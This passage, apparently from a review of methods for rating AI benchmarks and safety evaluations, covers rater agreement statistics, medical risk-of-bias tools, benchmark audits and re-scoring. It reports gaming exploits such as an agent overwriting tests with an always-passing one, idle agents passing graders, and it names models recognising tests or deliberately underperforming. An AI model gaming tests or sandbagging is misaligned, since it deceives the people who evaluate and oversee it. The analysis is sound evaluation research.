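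The rule on model answers would partly reverse for jailbreak tests. In a study of medical advice, rating only the best of five answers exaggerates how well the chatbot usually performs. In a jailbreak test, an attacker can try five times and needs to succeed only once, so the worst answer may be the right one to count. If a model gives unsafe help in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A reviewer would have to check whether the number of attempts matched the threat, which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried.

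The outcomes domain would need a pass mark fixed in advance. *MERCI Cards* admits that it set none for the separate qualities it scored. Its system averaged 0.92, but would have failed on two qualities if the minimum for each had been 0.80. When a company chooses its threshold after seeing the scores, a reviewer cannot tell whether the company picked that threshold so that its model would pass.

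## Do raters and instruments agree?

A rating means little if a second person, using the same instrument on the same study, would give a different one. Every instrument for rating AI evaluations requires judgments on which raters can disagree, such as whether a benchmark meets a criterion partly or fully, or whether a researcher's questions are close enough to what patients ask. To measure how much ratings depend on the rater, researchers have several people rate the same material separately and compare the results.

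### Agreement and chance

The share of matching ratings can be misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose reviewers A and B rate 100 chatbot studies as low or high risk of bias for blinding, and give the same rating to 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Set of studies | Both say high | Both say low | Only A says high | Only B says high | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
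|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of them high risk | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Nearly all low risk | 2 | 88 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 |

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the second set, each reviewer rated 93 studies "low" and 7 "high". If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 87 studies (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87). They agreed on 90, which is 3 of the 13 further agreements possible, and 3 ÷ 13 is 0.23. This low figure reflects a real problem, because the reviewers agreed on only two of the 12 studies that at least one of them rated "high".

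Real ratings can also have the same percent agreement but different kappas. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared the ratings that different reviews had given the same physiotherapy trials. Agreement was 66.7% for both selective reporting and "other sources of bias", but kappa was 0.45 for selective reporting and 0.31 for other sources of bias.

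Researchers often call a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. These labels are only a convention, and a regulator might need much more than moderate agreement.

### Figures for the AI instruments

For their review of construct validity, Bean and colleagues had two reviewers code a random 46 of the 445 papers. The average kappa over 30 multiple-choice questions was 0.524. They used the Brennan–Prediger version, which calculates chance agreement from the number of possible answers, regardless of how often raters chose each one. With two possible answers, chance agreement is always 50%, so both sets in the table above would have a kappa of 0.80. This probably inflates kappa for questions where almost every paper gets the same answer, such as whether a paper's claims stayed within its own definition.

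BenchRisk's test used more raters and much less material. Five of its authors separately judged whether BBQ, the social bias benchmark, had adopted each of the 196 mitigations. All five agreed on 117 of them and split four to one on 33. They split three to two on the other 46, nearly a quarter of the list, so the answer for those depended heavily on who was rating. On average, two raters matched about 79% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.53.

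This figure is for people working alone, whereas a second reviewer checked all of BenchRisk's published scores. That probably helps, since the majority view of the five raters was generally closer than their individual answers to those of one of BBQ's authors. But all five had helped write the instrument, and outsiders might agree less. A test on one benchmark also cannot show whether different raters would rank 26 benchmarks in the same order.

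The Alberta tool for chatbot studies has the highest figure for rater agreement. In its pilot, pairs of physicians gave matching ratings 86.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement was best on how researchers selected the questions (15 of 16 studies, kappa 0.86) and worst on how they selected the model's answers (11 of 16, kappa 0.30). These figures are very uncertain because the pilot included so few studies. A rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the lowest kappa at about −0.2 to 0.8. Ye and colleagues call the answer-selection part of the tool experimental, and they acknowledge that their overall threshold let strong domains make up for weak ones.

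The tool's kappa was 0.63 before peer review. It rose to 0.70 when the group dropped its ratings of reporting and conflicts of interest. The percentages imply that the raters had agreed on only about 73% of the dropped ratings. The physicians did not rate any study again, so they were no more consistent than before.

At least two reviewers scored each benchmark separately for BetterBench before agreeing on a final score, so the data to calculate a kappa must have existed, but the paper's main text gives no agreement statistic. Reuel and colleagues report that no pair needed a third reviewer, but the pairs may still have had large differences to settle. They also describe individual scores as "deterministic", which would require any other pair to reach the same scores. Small differences can matter near BetterBench's threshold of 10. Raising the scores on two of the 14 design criteria by one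 step each adds 0.7 to the average, enough to take a benchmark from 9.5 to above 10.

### Medicine's experience with RoB 2

Medical reviewers often disagree too, even with a mature tool. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which four people applied RoB 2 to 70 trials, with a kappa of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). An early report on the first 30 trials, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues), gave a kappa of 0.27 for the overall judgement. The raters were experienced but had not practised on shared examples beforehand.

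Written instructions seem to help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, had four raters assess 16 trials of cannabis-based treatments for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, kappa for the overall judgement was −0.15, worse than chance. The team then wrote a guide to answering RoB 2's questions for this treatment and disease. Practising and writing the guide took about 40 hours. Kappa rose to 0.11 for the first five trials and reached 0.42 for the other 11, while the average time per trial fell from nearly three hours to 41 minutes. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from easier trials among the 11.

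D'Souza and colleagues give an example of such a guide in their review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. They decided that people who dropped out had probably started using again. A trial that counted dropouts as relapses could therefore get a low-risk rating for missing data, while one that estimated the missing outcomes by multiple imputation, a standard statistical method, could only be rated high risk. This rule makes the team's ratings consistent, but a team with the opposite rule would be just as consistent and reach different ratings. *Elaborating on the assessment of the risk of bias in prognostic studies* notes more generally that kappa measures agreement between raters, and can make their ratings look better than they are if both make the same error.

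Agreement within a team may not extend to other teams. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* tested this with RoB 2's predecessor on 109 physiotherapy trials. Two outside reviewers agreed on a rating for each trial without seeing the ratings in the Cochrane reviews. Kappa between their overall ratings and Cochrane's was 0.02. It reached 0.62 only for how the trial generated its random sequence, which is a fairly factual matter. No one has tested BetterBench's scores this way, and such a test would be more informative than the kappa its own reviewers could have calculated.

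### Why the kappas are not comparable

| Instrument | Raters and material | What the kappa covers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues' review | Two reviewers for each of 46 papers | Average over 30 questions | 0.524 |
| BenchRisk | Five of its authors, one benchmark | Presence of 196 mitigations | 0.53 |
| AQAT:RoB | Two physicians for each of 16 studies | Nine ratings per study, pooled | 0.70 |
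| BetterBench | At least two authors for each of 24 benchmarks | None in the main text | None |
| RoB 2, no shared practice | Four raters, 70 trials | Overall judgement | 0.16 |
| RoB 2, with written guide | Four raters, last 11 trials | Overall judgement | 0.42 |

The figures do not show how the Alberta tool's reliability ranks against RoB 2's, although Ye and colleagues write that it is on par with or better than that of established tools, including RoB 2. RoB 2's figures of 0.16 and 0.42 are for the overall judgement, which the Alberta tool leaves to its users and the pilot did not test. An overall judgement is harder to agree on when one bad domain decides it, because a single disagreement can change the result. If two raters match on each of the Alberta tool's nine ratings 86.1% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will fill in identical forms for only about a quarter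 of studies.

Agreement also depends on what raters are judging. It is easier to settle whether a benchmark has a public answer key than whether patients' disappointment affected a trial. Kappa also depends on how varied the studies are, as the invented example showed, and on which version of kappa is used. The safest comparisons are within one project, such as RoB 2 before and after the written guide, or the Alberta tool's best and worst domains.

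### When two instruments rate the same benchmark

Even perfectly consistent raters would get different results from different instruments. McGregor and colleagues compared BenchRisk's scores with BetterBench's and found no significant relationship in any of BenchRisk's five dimensions. This is surprising because BenchRisk took some of its failure modes and mitigations from BetterBench's criteria, and Anka Reuel, who co-led BetterBench, also co-authored BenchRisk.

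MMLU and GPQA, the two question-answering benchmarks that BetterBench contrasts, show how the results diverge.

| Score | MMLU | GPQA | GPQA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench average (out of 15) | 5.5 | 11.0 | +5.5 |
| BenchRisk mean (out of 100) | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Correctness | 36 | 70 | +34 |
| Intelligibility | 39 | 60 | +21 |
| Longevity | 11 | 5 | −6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 50 | 42 | −8 |
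| Consistency | 62 | 36 | −26 |

GPQA's clear lead on BetterBench almost disappears in BenchRisk's mean.

McGregor and colleagues expected some conflict between the instruments over open test data. BetterBench gives points for making test data accessible, whereas BenchRisk's longevity dimension penalises this because it risks contamination. Reuel and colleagues credit GPQA's precautions, naming it as one of the few benchmarks that pioneered encrypting test items or marking them with a unique identifier, yet its BenchRisk longevity score is lower than MMLU's.

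Open data accounts for little of the difference in this pair, however, because both benchmarks are public. The six-point gap in longevity reduces GPQA's lead in the mean by only 1.2 points. The gap in consistency reduces it by more than five points, probably because GPQA has far fewer questions.

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI shows the effect more clearly, because BenchRisk rated its private and public versions separately. The private version has a mean score of 61 and the public version 49. About three-quarters of that gap comes from longevity, where the private version scored 52 and the public version 9. The public version would do better on BetterBench's criterion for access to test data.

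The instruments could still be related, even though no significant relationship was found. BetterBench rated only 24 benchmarks, and BenchRisk covered only some of them. Even with all 24, a correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one. GPQA leads MMLU by about as much on BenchRisk's correctness score as it does on BetterBench.

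McGregor and colleagues attribute the differences to the instruments' purposes, since BetterBench does not assume that AI developers will try to beat the test or that users will skip the documentation. Anyone who asks for a "high-quality" benchmark therefore needs to say which instrument's rating they mean.

### Twenty-five scales for one set of trials

In 1999, Jüni and colleagues showed how much the choice of instrument can matter. They used 25 quality scales to score 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery. For each scale, they separated the high-quality trials from the rest and calculated whether the newer form, low-molecular-weight heparin, prevented more clots than the standard one.

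The answer depended on the scale. With six scales, the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials favored it. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed a benefit. With the remaining 12, trial quality made little difference to the result. A reviewer who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have recommended the newer drug or seen no reason to, depending on the scale used.

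Total scores had no significant association with the size of the effect, but trials in which the people assessing the outcome knew which drug a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average (confidence interval 1% to 57%). Concealed assignment and the handling of dropouts, which reviewers often check, had no significant association with the size of the effect in these trials.

In a letter titled *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000) called the study unfair to their group because it used a checklist they had developed in 1990 and since changed. They agreed that readers should be critical of how much checklists vary. A newer version of their checklist might have done better, but reviewers would still have had many scales to choose from.

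Medical researchers concluded that they should stop adding up points, and instead judge each relevant feature separately and examine its influence on the results. RoB 2 follows this advice and has no total score. BetterBench's average and BenchRisk's mean are summary scores of the kind that failed in medicine, although both projects also publish the component scores.

### Developers as raters

McGregor and colleagues want benchmark developers to score their own work, and expect these scores to replace outsiders' scores. They found that most disagreements about BBQ came from rater error or matters of opinion, and think developers would make fewer errors because they know their benchmarks well. Outsiders also cannot give credit for unpublished precautions, so their scores may be too low.

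They also argue that a developer's paper is no stronger evidence of a precaution than a direct statement from the same developer. This is partly right, since both come from the same people. But outsiders can check what a paper says about public code or data, while they can't check a promise that nobody has shared the private test items with a paying partner.

The BBQ test suggests that self-scoring may work least well for intelligibility, which depends on whether users will understand the results. One of BBQ's authors gave answers close to the other raters' in four dimensions but differed more in this one. Developers may find it hard to judge how clearly they have explained a score because they already know what it means.

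Lo, Mertz and Loeb (2014) tested self-scoring in medicine in *Newcastle-Ottawa Scale*. They asked researchers who had published cohort studies on severe influenza to answer every item of a risk-of-bias scale about their own studies, then compared the answers with those of independent reviewers. Benchmark researchers could copy this design, preferably before self-scores replace independent ones. Benchmark developers would have a stronger incentive to rate themselves well, though, because they would be competing in a public ranking, while the influenza researchers had little to gain from a good rating.

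### Language models as raters

Using language models would be much cheaper than paying experts to spend 40 hours preparing. In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, Leucuța, Urda-Cîmpean and colleagues (2025) asked four models the tool's 11 signalling questions about each of ten diagnostic test studies. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the consensus of two experts and the reasoning was sound. The models averaged 73% correct, ranging from 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 74% for Grok 3.

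Some of the mistakes were basic. Models confused who was blinded to what, judged a test accurate because doctors used it widely, or rated the timing of two tests as low risk when the paper had not reported that timing. Leucuța and colleagues conclude that models can assist reviewers but need human supervision.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is also unclear how far 73% falls short of human performance. The experts reached their answers by discussion, and the low kappas for RoB 2 suggest that an expert working alone might often disagree with such a consensus too.

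*GUEST* (Kitchenham, Pizard and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering researchers, is more restrictive. It advises reviewers to use language models only to check human ratings of risk of bias and strength of evidence. One reason is that software engineering has no agreed risk-of-bias tools for many types of study, so nobody can consistently measure how well a model rates those studies. There is no agreed tool for automatically graded safety tests either, so the same problem applies to them.

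A model may also have seen the right answers during training. Kitchenham and colleagues cite a review of 29 papers that tested how well language models select studies for systematic reviews. Of the papers that tested models on published reviews, only one chose reviews that could not have been in the model's training data. The guidelines therefore recommend testing models during new reviews, before there are ratings to memorise, and comparing their output with the work of at least two people. BetterBench and BenchRisk publish their ratings online, so a model that reproduced them might have memorised them.

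## Do low ratings go with wrong results?

Studies that fail a risk-of-bias item should give systematically different results from comparable studies that meet it. Agreement between raters doesn't show this, because raters can agree perfectly on an item that has no bearing on whether a study's result is right. Medical researchers have tested for such differences with several of the concerns behind RoB 2, with mixed results. AI researchers have shown that particular flaws change particular scores, sometimes by a lot, but they have barely begun to check whether ratings identify the benchmarks with wrong scores.

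### How medical researchers test an item

Researchers start with a set of meta-analyses, each pooling trials of one treatment for one condition. Within each meta-analysis, they compare the results of trials that have a flaw with the results of those that don't, then average the difference over the whole set. Comparing trials of the same treatment keeps them from mistaking the effect of a stronger treatment for bias.

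They express the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. Suppose the sound trials of a drug give an odds ratio of 0.80 for death, meaning the drug cuts the odds of dying by a fifth, and the flawed trials give 0.60. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, so the flawed trials exaggerate the benefit by 25%.

*Empirical Evidence of Bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials that failed to conceal the next assignment from staff exaggerated the benefit by 41%, and those that reported concealment unclearly exaggerated it by 30%. An exaggeration of 41% would turn a true odds ratio of 0.80 into 0.47. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated the benefit by 17%. Trials that excluded participants after randomisation showed no larger effects, even though this also sounds like a serious flaw, but incomplete reporting may have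 hidden a difference.

A larger study, MetaBLIND (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found weaker evidence that unblinded trials exaggerate effects. It covered 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. For subjective outcomes, trials with unblinded assessors gave almost the same results as trials with blinded ones, with a ratio of 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). The ratio for trials that were not double-blind was 1.02 (0.90 to 1.13). Where patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio for unblinded trials was 0.91, but the interval of 0.61 to 1.34 is consistent with either a large exaggeration or none.

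Unblinded trials differ from blinded ones in other ways that could mask the effect of blinding, so MetaBLIND does not prove that blinding is useless, and Moustgaard and colleagues advise keeping it as a safeguard. But the study does show that an item can be plausible, and appear in every tool, without clear evidence that it predicts wrong results. The results from Jüni's 17 heparin trials had suggested the opposite on both concealment and blinding, so a small sample can easily mislead.

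### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the main attempt to connect ratings of AI benchmarks with errors in their scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the checklist for tests in which a model works through a task in several steps, such as by running code or using a website.

The checklist assesses task validity and outcome validity separately. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task when, and only when, it has the ability the benchmark targets. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success when, and only when, the agent has succeeded. Ten items cover task validity, such as whether agents are unable to access the answers. The outcome items depend on how the benchmark grades. If it runs the agent's code against tests, raters ask whether anyone verified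 those tests. If a language model does the grading, they ask for evidence of its accuracy. Another 13 items cover reporting.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven failed at least one task item, seven failed at least one outcome item, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then ran experiments to find out how much the flaws mattered. The table shows the errors they report for six benchmarks and the number of applicable checklist items each benchmark met.

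| Benchmark | What agents do | Task items met | Outcome items met | Error in the score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | Up to 100 too high |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | Up to 40 too high |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 31 too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Using a web browser | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 28 too low |
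| WebArena | Using websites | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | About 2 too high |

The number of failed items is a poor guide to the size of the error. WebArena did worst on task validity but had one of the smallest errors. τ-bench met every task item, yet an agent that does nothing can pass 38% of its airline tasks. Those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks only that the database has not changed. The idle agent beats one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%, and an agent that simply outputs all the data reaches 40%. The paper's introduction presents the idle agent's success as a failure of task validity, but the item-by-item marks record it under outcome validity, so the classification is inconsistent even within the paper.

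The error figures also measure different things. Those for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are upper limits on bias, because they show what a cheating or idle agent could score. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the tests with one that always passes, but the models on its leaderboard may not have done so. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld are estimates of actual bias. For KernelBench, researchers ran code generated by an earlier project against better tests and found that many programs marked correct were wrong. For OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered the score of a real agent, UI-TARS.

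The clearest before-and-after case is CVE-Bench, the team's own test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. Without repairs, two flaws would have made models look more dangerous than they were. The first involved a type of attack in which the agent makes a database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command but not whether the database had executed it, which inflated success rates by 32.5 points. The second flaw let agents reach a server that only a successful attack should have reached, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

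These findings show that the checklist can help people find serious flaws, which is a good reason for developers to use it. They don't show that benchmarks with good marks have accurate scores, because Zhu and colleagues ran experiments only on the flaws they had flagged. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, met every task and outcome item, but the team didn't re-score it to see whether it was more accurate. In MetaBLIND's terms, the study lacks a comparison group without the flaw.

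SWE-bench Verified suggests that good marks can be falsely reassuring. It got a perfect mark for task validity and credit for verified test cases, although the written reason for that credit is that its paper mentions no verification. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

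### Re-scoring the same answers

AI researchers can measure a flaw's effect on a result more directly than medical researchers, who can't repeat a trial on the same patients with the assessors blinded. Anyone who has saved a model's answers can grade them again with one flaw removed, and any change in the score must then come from that flaw.

*Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) does this for several benchmarks that combine images and text. Their graders first try to extract the option the model chose, and use a cruder rule if that fails. On PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, this fallback rule raises Pixtral's score by 9.7 points and Llama's by 2. But the rule also runs when the grader has already extracted an answer, and can override it. This lowers Llama's score by 21 points, because the rule replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on about a quarter of the questions.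 The same flaw can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, so a "high risk" rating would not show whether a score is too high or too low.

In 2026, several teams also repaired the questions and answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect grading.

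After the repair, the scores of the seven models in the main table rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points on the text-only questions. The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. On the questions where the problem or the answer had changed, scores rose from between 8% and 20% to between 43% and 52%, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model's gain of 8.2 points on the text-only questions was among the smaller ones.

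The largest changes come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. The table gives each model's percentage score before and after the audit.

| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
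| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

On PHYBench, most of the error came from the grader, which compares formulas by their form. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last to first among the three models after the researchers replaced the grader and removed 13 faulty questions.

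These errors made the models look less capable. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, the same kind of error would make a model look safer than it is.

### What the audits can't settle

The physics figures overstate what repair alone achieved. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they could find faults that had lowered the model's score, but not questions where the model had matched a wrong answer key. They also removed the faulty questions from these four benchmarks instead of repairing them.

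Removing questions could by itself explain the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics, which lost 86 of its 202 questions. If the model had got none of those 86 right, removing them would have raised its score from 47% to 82%, which is more than the 79% that Ansari and colleagues report. The choice of questions may also explain why GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini on UGPhysics, since the physicists never looked for questions that had been unfair only to Gemini. On PHYBench, removing 13 questions could have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 26.5% to about 30%, so the new grading must account for nearly all of the change.

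CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives the most trustworthy comparison. The physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of those and used the same grader before and after the repairs. Scores still rose by 26 to 32 points.

Audits can also be flawed. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* describes one that nearly went wrong on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images. Applying the fallback rule directly to the models' raw answers seemed to add 10 points. But the real grader first has a language model extract the answer, and with that step the effect shrank to 0.9 points. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports a worse case, in which software for re-scoring TruthfulQA could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong.

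In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was highest in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2%, and about half of the problems there were in the grading. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, and changed the ranking of models.

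The flags are far from perfect. An earlier version of the auditor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found 14 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers independently fixed, and only 58% of its findings matched a fix. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the unmatched findings were real problems the maintainers had missed. Higher scores after the flagged tasks are removed are weak evidence, because those tasks may be harder than average.

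To deal with that, a study needs a comparison group. Balepur and colleagues came close with BenchMarker, their tool for auditing multiple-choice questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that, in their work, removing badly written questions from benchmarks changed the ranking of models more than removing the same number of questions at random. This suggests that writing flaws affect results, though the flawed questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty. Testing every model on both the original and a corrected version of each question would be a fairer comparison, but correcting the questions takes skilled people. When Balepur and colleagues had language models rewrite flawed questions, BenchMarker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten ones.

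### Does BenchRisk predict how long a benchmark lasts?

McGregor and colleagues ran a small test of longevity, one of BenchRisk's dimensions. If the longevity scores are right, models should reach the top of benchmarks with low longevity scores sooner. The test used the seven benchmarks that had a human baseline and were at least a year old. For each, they recorded the best score at release and the first score to beat the human baseline.

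Model scores on ARC-AGI-Private, which has the second-highest longevity score of all 26 benchmarks, rose more slowly between 2019 and mid-2024 than scores on the other six benchmarks in the comparison. BenchRisk predicts this pattern, but McGregor and colleagues warn that the sample is far too small for any conclusion. The contrast depends largely on ARC-AGI-Private, where scores may have stayed low because the puzzles were hard for the models of the time rather than because they were secret. A fast rise is also a doubtful sign of failure, since scores rise both when models repeat answers they saw in training and when models get better.

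### Judging benchmarks by their scores

Two projects avoid expert ratings altogether and calculate a benchmark's quality from the scores that models get on it. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, use three measures. One is how widely a benchmark spreads models out, and another is how seldom a smaller model answers a question that a larger one from the same family gets wrong. The third is how well the benchmark's ranking of models agrees with those of other benchmarks in its field:

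Consistency of benchmark i = average of τ(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all other benchmarks j in the field

Here rᵢ is the order in which benchmark i ranks the models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Qian and colleagues tested 11 models, which form 55 pairs, and count a τ of 0.7 as high consistency. If two benchmarks rank 8 pairs in opposite orders, τ is (47 − 8) ÷ 55, or 0.71, just above that threshold.

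The 15 benchmarks scored between 0.52 and 0.79. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, scored lowest but ranked first on the combined quality score, because models' scores on it vary widely and it has few questions on which a smaller model beat a larger one.

Low agreement with other benchmarks can be a useful warning. If one mathematics benchmark ranks models quite differently from four others, someone should check its answer key. But the benchmark could also be measuring something the others miss, as a good safety benchmark should when the others measure capability.

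High agreement is even harder to interpret. The 11 models range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, so benchmarks on unrelated subjects might agree mainly because scores track model size, as in Kearns's leaderboard analysis. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a fault, such as leaked questions. An error that affects every model alike also leaves the rankings unchanged. HLE and its repaired version rank the seven models in the same order, so τ would be close to 1 even though every original score was about 8 to 12 points too low. A safety decision often depends on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold, and in that case its score matters more than its rank.

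The second project, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 158 benchmarks, using scores from the technical reports of 117 models. It rates each benchmark on how well it separates models, how much room for improvement is left and how many capable models have reported scores on it, with roughly equal weight on each.

HLE, which has 1,143 revised questions, ranks first in this index, and SWE-Lancer, on which an agent can score 100% without doing the work, ranks second. Faulty questions can even raise a benchmark's rank, because they lower scores, which looks like room for improvement. If errors in the answer key lower every model's score by 10 points, the benchmark's index value rises by about 0.036, other things being equal, while only 0.008 separates third place from sixth.

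Zhu, Wang and colleagues checked their index against benchmarks that the field already regards as used up or still active. The active ones averaged 0.605 and the used-up ones 0.225. The researchers describe this as face validity, which is fair, since the check shows that hard and popular benchmarks score higher on the index but not whether the benchmarks' answers are right.

### The missing study

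A proper test of the ratings would combine the medical design with the re-scoring that AI benchmarks allow. Researchers would draw a large sample of benchmarks and have people rate each one with several instruments, using only the paper, data and code available at release. A second team that had not seen the ratings would audit every benchmark and re-score the same saved answers from the same models. The researchers would then check whether benchmarks that failed an item needed larger corrections than similar benchmarks that met it.

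Relying on already published corrections would take less work, but it would bias the result, because people look for faults where they have a reason to. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed, and later audited its suggested replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An obscure benchmark with a worse answer key might never be audited and would then count as sound. The auditors would also have to check answers marked right as carefully as those marked wrong, at least in a random sample.

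Keeping raters blind would be difficult for well-known benchmarks. Anyone who knows about τ-bench's idle agent will give that benchmark a lower rating, so the sample should favour less familiar benchmarks, and raters should declare what they already know. Flaws can raise or lower scores, so the main outcome should be the size of the correction, with its direction recorded separately. For safety benchmarks, the researchers should also record whether the correction moved any model's score across the developer's threshold.

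The study would have to cover more benchmarks than any set of ratings so far. BetterBench rated 24 and BenchRisk 26. Suppose that 10% of the benchmarks that meet an item need a large correction, compared with 30% of those that fail it. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 62 benchmarks in each group, or about 124 in all if the groups are equal. Disagreement between raters would put some benchmarks in the wrong group and so raise the number needed. The 168 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected would be enough to start with, and their published flags could help the auditors decide where to look first, as long as they also checked tasks without flags.

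## What the instruments omit about safety evidence

A rating can flag a risk of error only if the instrument has an item for it. Safety evidence can mislead in at least six ways that have little to do with how well the benchmark is built. Testers may put too little effort into drawing out the model's full ability (elicitation). The model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or it may deliberately perform below its ability. The company may withhold unfavourable results. It has a stake in the outcome whenever it tests its own model, and it may release a different version from the one it tested.

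The table shows how far five instruments cover these problems. "Partly" means an item touches on the problem, or the instrument mentions it without rating it. The entries for Yu and colleagues' checklist are based on its ten recommendations. McGregor and colleagues describe only some of BenchRisk's 57 failure modes in their paper and publish the full list online, so "not described" means not described in the paper.

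| Problem | BetterBench | Bean checklist | Yu checklist | BenchRisk | AQAT:RoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not described | Partly |
| Evaluation awareness | Absent | Absent | Absent | Not described | Absent |
| Deliberate underperformance | Absent | Partly | Absent | Not described | Absent |
| Unpublished or selectively reported tests | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
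| Developers testing their own models | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly |
| Tested version differs from the deployed one | Absent | Absent | Partly | Not described | Absent |

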